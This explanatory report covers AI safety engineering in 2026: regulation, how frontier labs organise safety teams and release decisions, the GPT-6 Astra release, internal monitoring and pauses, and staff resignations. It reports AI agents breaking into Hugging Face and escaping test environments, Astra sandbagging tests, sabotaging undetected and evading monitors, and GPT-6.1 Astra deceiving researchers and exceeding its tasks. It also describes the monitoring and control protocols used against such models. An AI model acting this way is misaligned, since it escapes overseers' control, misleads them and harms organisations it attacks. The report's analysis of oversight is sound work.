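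In November the OCC (2026) gave its bank examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents, covering subjects such as permitted uses, human control, testing and recovery from failure. The framework rates risk by what a system could do rather than how advanced it is, so a simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. It supplements existing practice and does not set new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An engineer responsible for a bank's AI agent therefore has a good idea of what an examiner may ask, but still has no agreed way to validate the agent.

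A bank that buys a model from an AI company probably cannot see its training data or parameters, so the bank's validators are in much the same position as an outside evaluator with limited access. They can still test the model on the bank's own tasks, limit what it may do, and monitor the results.

### Jobs, approvals and postponed rules

Demand for some of these skills is growing, although the best-known figures mostly count other jobs. *The hottest new job pays over $200k* (Royle, 2026) reports a search of 72 million job listings by the careers site Ladders. In the first eight and a half months of 2026, Ladders found 2,529 postings that paid at least $100,000 and required experience in AI ethics, 36% more than in the same period of 2025. Postings from finance and insurance employers grew fastest, from 104 to 238, with Moody's, Citi and Deutsche Bank posting the most.

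Most of these employers want people for governance and compliance, though some of the jobs involve monitoring AI systems or testing models for bias. The word "governance" appears in 36% of the surrounding text and "fairness" in 8%. Only two of the 5,613 postings that asked for AI ethics had the title "AI ethicist". Ladders' founder, Marc Cenedella, says companies are mostly hiring compliance directors, risk managers and engineers, and adding responsibility for AI to their duties. Ladders, a careers site for well-paid jobs, covers only part of the market and has an interest in announcing a boom. The increase is probably real, but it doesn't show how many more safety engineers banks employ, or whether these jobs grew faster than vacancies across the economy.

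Product approvals are another indirect measure of the number of jobs. The FDA's first list of AI-enabled medical devices, in 2021, had 343 entries, and by January 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000. About three quarters are for radiology. Each device needed a risk file and somebody to maintain it, but a company can spread one team across several devices, so the number of jobs may not have tripled as approvals did.

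Employers in Europe now have more time to hire. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data checks, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to a package of changes (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). These moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready.

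The package also took machinery out of the rules that apply directly. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the EU's separate law on machines. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to this gap on behalf of European trade unions. They imagine a forklift truck that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a worker, and that keeps no record from which anyone could find out why. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot give workers protections that the law does not. Ordinary product safety law still applies to the forklift, so its maker needs a safety engineer either way. The delay mainly affects how soon that engineer must produce evidence about the AI.

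### Is safety work at AI companies engineering?

Some people trained in traditional safety engineering think AI companies have borrowed its vocabulary without its methods. Heidy Khlaaf, a systems safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, made this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as safety, because a system can do exactly what its developers intend and still hurt people if the developers overlooked a hazard. Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain, a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Without one, an assessor has nothing to measure the risk against. In a 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they meant replacing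 established methods and risk limits with vaguer ones of the companies' own.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes a related criticism in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studied accidents in software-controlled systems, and argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its users, managers and regulators. The same sepsis program could be harmless in a hospital where nurses check every patient regardless of what the program reports, and dangerous in one that has cut its staff. On this view, an engineer cannot establish that a model is safe by testing only the model, however good the tests are.

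Defenders of the newer methods reply that a general-purpose model has no single use from which to derive a list of hazards, because millions of people ask it for things its developers never imagined. It may also recognise a test and behave differently without having been programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests only because people had programmed them to. Engineers therefore have to find out by experiment what a model tends to do, and look for methods that would work even if it were trying to mislead them. Much of the research at AI companies and evaluators aims to do this, and the older standards offer little help with it.

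The critics reply that an aircraft manufacturer that could not describe the limits of its product would not get permission to sell it, and that AI companies chose to make their products open-ended. So the disagreement is partly about whether the lack of a specification is a reason to invent new methods or to restrict the product. Evidence about testing techniques cannot settle that, because the answer depends on how much risk people should accept in return for a general-purpose tool, and on who gets to decide.

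Despite their disagreements, AI safety and traditional safety engineering share some methods. In 2022 Khlaaf and colleagues at OpenAI published a hazard analysis of models that write code. Simon Mylius (2025) applied Leveson's technique to a published plan for preventing an AI agent from causing harm. By examining how each controller in the system could give a harmful command or fail to give a needed one, Mylius found possible causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have also taken up safety cases, though nobody has yet shown that one can justify confidence in a highly capable model.

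Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents in 2026 suggest both a use and a limit of conventional hazard analysis. Engineers doing such an analysis would probably have asked what would happen if the test environment failed to keep the models off the internet. They would have been much less likely to predict that a model would recognise evidence of a real target and explain it away, which reviewers learned by experiment.

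In most Canadian provinces, a person needs a licence to use the title "engineer", and licensed engineers have a duty to the public that can override their employer's wishes. Safety staff at AI companies generally have no such licence, and neither do most people who write software, including software for cars. The body that sets US licensing exams dropped its exam for software engineers in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years.

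## Where do safety teams sit in an AI company, and what can they stop?

Safety engineers at AI companies have much less legal backing than a licensed engineer who refuses to approve a bridge, so what they can stop depends mainly on their position in the company and on the company's own rules. Some can halt a training run or block a user. Senior managers usually decide whether to release a model, and safety engineers give them evidence and advice.

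### Where companies put their safety staff

Frontier AI companies usually organize safety work in several ways at once. One is a separate research group, such as Anthropic's interpretability team. It can spend years on a problem that no current product has, and its managers have less reason to play down a fault because they don't have to meet a launch date. But the group has to ask other people for computing power and access to the newest models. It also can't put its own methods into a product, so they go unused if the people training the next model are too busy to adopt them.

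Safety staff can also work inside the teams that train models. They see each version as soon as it exists and can change its training data within days. However, they share managers and deadlines with colleagues who are trying to make the model more useful, and a small loss of safety can seem acceptable in return. Anthropic made this kind of trade-off when it chose to release the more usable version of Claude Mythos 5.

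A product safeguards group runs the filters and monitors on deployed models. It sees real misuse every day, and it can block a request or ban an account without asking the people who trained the model. But it often receives the model late, and it can restrict a dangerous ability but not remove it. It also hears from customers whenever a filter blocks legitimate work. When the company's own staff use a model, the filters may not be running. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that companies had run models internally without such safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged doing so in the tests in which their models attacked real organisations.

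A fourth group tests for catastrophic risks under the company's safety framework, a written policy on which dangers to test for and what the company must do when a model reaches a threshold. The framework gives the group's results a formal role in release decisions, but it covers only a few kinds of risk. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 and now handles it under other policies.

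The testers also need enough time with the finished model. In 2024 OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The internal teams that companies have promised under the White House accord would have another position, because they would check everyone else's controls.

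### Who writes the report, who decides and who can object

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in most detail. Staff test the model and compile the results in a capabilities report. If the model has reached a threshold, they write a second report on the safeguards, which covers how well each one works and how someone could still cause severe harm. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

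Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It has to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

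An engineer who disagrees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework, but neither right gives the engineer a vote.

OpenAI's board safety committee has the strongest formal power. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and in October 2025 California and Delaware made its oversight part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure as a business. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

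Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten February 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025 |
| Main evidence | A report on capabilities and another on safeguards | A risk report every three to six months | A safety case for a model that reaches a threshold |
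| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| How staff can object | Report a suspected breach under a company policy | Report a suspected breach anonymously to the officer, or to the board if it concerns the officer | The framework sets out no separate procedure |

Anthropic's policy is the clearest about who is responsible, because it assigns the job to a specific post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the officer may not be independent of the people who build the models. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also the company's chief science officer. Google DeepMind's framework names no individual, so an outsider cannot tell whose refusal would stop a release.

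All three companies' safety frameworks take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them too. Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped an earlier promise that, regardless of what competitors did, it would stop training if its safeguards fell behind. A safety engineer who cites the company's framework in an argument about a release may therefore find that its requirements have changed.

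California law gives some staff firmer protection. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to give employees who assess or manage serious safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting a catastrophic danger, and they may not retaliate against those who report one. The law does not require a developer to delay a release when an employee objects. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

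### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a well-documented case of safety findings slowing a model down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

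On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the lower of two thresholds, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage from inside the company. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

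OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how engineers settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have described those flaws. The engineers built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

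Engineers also had to show that the safeguards worked against both malicious users and the model itself. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The filters around the model would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. To test for misconduct, the engineers took the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack and placed decoy targets nearby. Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that a model's awareness of being tested limits what alignment tests can show.

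On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Under the framework, this decision should follow a review by the Safety Advisory Group and approval by the leadership. *Path to Astra* reports the company's conclusion but not the group's advice or whether anyone disagreed.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. It published the system card with a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which reported that when researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being noticed and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI said Astra broke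 safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and it added monitoring for whenever customers' copies of the model used tools.

The findings led to stricter security, more testing and limits on who could use what. It is harder to judge how much they delayed the release. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, but *Path to Astra* does not give OpenAI's original release date.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule, and nobody outside the company had the power to settle the question. For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. *Path to Astra* describes in general terms what the safeguards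 must achieve, such as rapidly containing a model that acts without permission, but it sets no pass mark. OpenAI arguably did specify its requirements before it resumed the riskiest work, though it was arguably also writing the standard while trying to meet it.

Later that month, test results apparently led OpenAI to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). This is stronger evidence than the Astra delay that alignment results can outweigh a product plan if they are bad enough. It does not show whether safety staff forced the decision or executives would have made it anyway.

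### Stopping a model inside the company

A rule about releases cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

OpenAI also changed how it monitors training and testing. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On paper, this gives safety staff more power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release, because they can pause the run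 without first persuading an executive.

This power depends on monitoring that detects problems. As Gioino notes, OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors. In September, after another escape, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. During research, models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The fast stop helps if somebody gives the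 order in time, but in July the agents had been at work for days.

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Pauses can also delay safety research, because it uses the same machines and models. When OpenAI moved projects to the more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work so that this work could resume sooner.

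### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI's history is the best record of how much authority safety teams have, because the company has reorganised its safety staff several times and former employees have described the results in public.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over those four years. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If the total increased tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%.

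Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it close to the promised share.

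If that account is right, the team did not get what it needed, despite a public promise and a co-founder in charge, because other people controlled the computers. The monitoring introduced in 2026 avoids this difficulty because it is a condition of running the model, so its share of computing grows with use and no team has to ask for it. But monitoring catches bad behaviour in today's models, while Superalignment was meant to solve a problem that did not yet exist.

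OpenAI seems to have continued alignment research after dissolving the team. Some of the team's members stayed, the company still advertises for alignment researchers, and it tested Astra's alignment more thoroughly than that of earlier models. But something may still have been lost, because a scattered team can publish as many papers without having a senior leader whose whole job is to argue for work on the long-term problem.

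OpenAI also closed two smaller teams. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public, was broken up in February 2026. Neither team did much engineering, so their closure is weak evidence of who can stop a model.

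The Preparedness team matters more, because its job was to test for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's first preparedness framework, from December 2023, provided for both this team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

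Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement and that nobody appears to have lost a job. Specialists in biological risk may even work better beside the people who build the biology filters. But Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. According to OpenAI, Jain does, but one executive with many other duties may not be able to replace a team that did nothing else. The framework's thresholds and the advisory group remained after the change. A few weeks later the company classified Astra as Critical, so the reorganisation evidently did not stop it from reaching an inconvenient conclusion about a model it wanted to sell.

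The next public criticism came from David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned and explained why in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026. He blamed mainly the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He wrote that moving quickly from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. In an NPR interview, he again called the culture "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

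Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices and, according to Digital Market Reports, that it slows down when needed.

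Recent events give each side some support. OpenAI had paused training twice since July and just cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does slow down. But both pauses followed escapes that its existing controls had failed to prevent, which is the pattern Robinson described. The cancelled launch fits his description less well, because internal tests found the problem before the public had the model.

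Robinson was well placed to see how launches affected safety work, and resigning from a senior job makes the criticism more credible. Still, one person's resignation cannot show how most safety staff see the company. Satisfied employees rarely write essays about it, and current employees may not feel free to speak. Shortly before Robinson left, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch, which covered the resignation, reported no connection between the two events.

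Team names and departures are an indirect measure of authority. A record of every recommendation the Safety Advisory Group has made, with the leadership's response to each, would show how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one. OpenAI already promises to document the reports and the group's decisions and reasoning, and to give employees a summary on request. Under its framework, the company also promises to publish, for major releases, the tests and their results, its reasons for deploying and, for models above the High threshold, information about the safeguards. It may shorten or redact what it publishes, and it does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendations.

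## Does safety work inside an AI company reduce risk or speed up development?

Safety work inside an AI company can both reduce risk and speed up development. Many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, and a more useful model earns money that pays for the next one. People who fear the technology disagree about which effect is larger. In 2026, some of them left the frontier companies and publicly explained why, while colleagues who shared their fears stayed.

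### Training from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a post-training method that uses a reward model. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed it at OpenAI partly as alignment research. Christiano saw it as a step towards harder methods such as debate, which need much of the same software.

RLHF worked very well on language models. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

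The two purposes are hard to separate because the same program can train a model to be more honest or to write better code, depending on which judgements engineers collect. Even a single judgement can serve both purposes, since people tend to prefer answers that are both harmless and correct, and answering correctly takes capability.

### How much did it speed up AI?

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023. He argued that researchers have to solve basic alignment problems before they can study harder ones, and that they learn more about how a method fails by building it than by predicting its faults. He also thought that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth money to them, so his work had only made this happen sooner. Avoiding RLHF would have carried its own risk, he argued, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress might then have come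 more suddenly.

He made what he called a wild guess at the harm, which was that between 2017 and 2020 his work on RLHF and early language models might have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. He argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also pointed out that hardly any company without links to Christiano's former team had built its own RLHF system by then, which suggests that others would not have built one soon.

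Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved. He expected that training on well-written sample conversations would have worked almost as well as RLHF. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it was soon insulting users. Commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that RLHF had been commercially essential. Others answered that Microsoft might have trained it badly.

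Christiano and Habryka ended up closer than they began. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI development by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated about 8 to 16, although Habryka worried more about the number of companies that had started competing. Nobody can observe a world without RLHF, so these estimates only indicate roughly how much the two disagreed. Whether a few weeks matter also depends on how people would have used the extra time.

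Christiano made two concessions that may matter more than the estimates. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on much smaller models than they did, so the alignment research that was supposed to follow RLHF could have waited. He also thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train large language models at all, which is capability work regardless of the motive.

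### Measuring safety apart from capability

If a model does better on a safety test only because it is more capable, a company can present the gain in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, measured how often this could happen.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put each test on a common scale and then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that best capture how the models differ:

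capability score = w₁ × result on test 1 + … + w₁₂ × result on test 12.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

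| Test | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
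| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and by that standard the top four tests in the table are also capability tests. More capable models did worse on the last two. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

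The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject, as with calibration, one of OpenAI's alignment aims. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that is 70% confident on every yes-or-no question and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time is equally well calibrated but scores 0.0475 because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

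With 26 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the 33.2% for Discrim-Eval could be due to chance. The correlations describe differences between models, not the effect of any particular method, so a technique could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable in other ways. MT-Bench measures whether people like a model's answers, which is only a small part of what alignment researchers now study.

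Richard Ren and others followed up in 2025 with MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. This separates honesty from accuracy, and they found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Companies have also moved towards testing behaviour, as in the blackmail scenarios at Anthropic and the decoy targets at OpenAI.

Newer tests have given mixed results. GPT-6 Astra did better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol in the decoy test, but it was also better at evading monitors. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, even though their failures can be more severe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). So a company cannot assume that making a model more capable will make it safer, or that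 capability and safety always conflict.

### The letter of July 2026

Many people inside the companies think safety work may need more time than competition allows. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

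The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

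This is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) overstated it as a call to slow down until people can be sure of controlling the models. The careful wording helped attract signatures, but Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, called it "softpedaling" and said that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts gave it comparable odds of disaster.

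The number of signatures passed 1,300 within days and reached 1,376 by 12 August. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous. The list includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as recruiters and sales staff. Olsson and Ziegler, who in 2018 encouraged engineers to enter the field, signed as Anthropic employees.

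Andrew Trask compared the letter's early signatures with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory. Employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since some may not have seen the letter or wanted their names on it. The signatures show that the worry extends well beyond safety teams, including to the people who run the companies.

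### Why some people left

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton thinks engineers could build the technical means to control the pace of AI, but that politicians will not act while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the companies. Companies that agreed to slow down together could also face lawsuits under competition law. Independent evaluators could supply some of the missing information, and Benton wants to show that such checks are possible.

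Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models rather than on safety, resigned in September after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. He left after only four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI.

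Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models, addressed researchers in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that safety efforts at these companies were not slowing the race enough. He rejected the argument that each company, or the United States, must reach self-improving AI before a less responsible rival does, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate the companies in time.

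Bengio's appeal draws on his own experience of playing down the risks for years because he did not want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He suspects that others are now making the same mistake. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero needs staff, so his appeal is also a recruitment letter, though he held these views about risk before he founded it.

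### Why others stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was Benton's manager, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and acknowledges that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Hubinger believes the company is "trying its best", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

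Samuel Marks, who ran the 2025 exercise on finding a hidden objective, also endorsed the warning while still at Anthropic. In a thread written in a personal capacity, Marks said that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology less safely or abuse it. Marks also wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority.

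Other safety staff used the July letter to describe their position. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks, and will eventually face a problem that needs more time. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that engineers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Both statements support slowing down, but they also give safety staff a reason to stay in their jobs for now, because somebody has to deal with the next model's risks whether or not governments act.

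Bengio accepts that there are reasons to stay at an AI company, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. METR's investigation at OpenAI showed how much a lack of access can limit outsiders. Access matters less for research such as *AuditBench*, which uses openly available models.

A less hopeful reason is resignation. Coxon told Time, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Money may also affect people's judgement. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so employees who owned shares had a strong financial reason to believe that their work was worthwhile. That does not make their arguments wrong, and Hubinger had worked on these problems for years before language models became lucrative.

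### Would someone less careful take the job?

People who stay often argue that a less conscientious person would replace them. This is a good reason to stay only if the replacement would be much worse. Suppose a safety engineer would find 20 serious faults in a year and the next-best candidate would find 18. Staying then means that only two more faults are found. It makes a much bigger difference if the company would otherwise leave the post empty or hire somebody who would find only five.

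The same reasoning gives a different answer for someone like Coxon. Capability researchers who leave do little to slow the company unless they are hard to replace. So rare skills are a reason for a safety engineer to stay and for a capability researcher to leave, if both think the company is moving too fast.

There is little direct evidence about who replaces whom in safety jobs. These jobs attract many applicants, which suggests that companies can usually find someone competent. But competent applicants may differ in their willingness to report bad news before a launch, which application figures don't measure. Benton's move also shows that people can leave a company and stay in safety work. METR has trouble hiring, so an experienced researcher may add more there than at Anthropic, provided that the companies still have staff willing to cooperate with METR.

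Bengio's appeal addresses people who put safety first, so if only they respond, the companies will keep everyone else. Even if every signatory of the July letter resigned, Anthropic would still have about nine tenths of its staff and OpenAI more than 95%. But those who left would include chief scientists and heads of safety, whom no company could replace quickly. The argument that one person's departure changes nothing does not apply to hundreds of people leaving together. Nobody has organised such a departure, so its effect is unknown.

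### Can insiders change what a company does?

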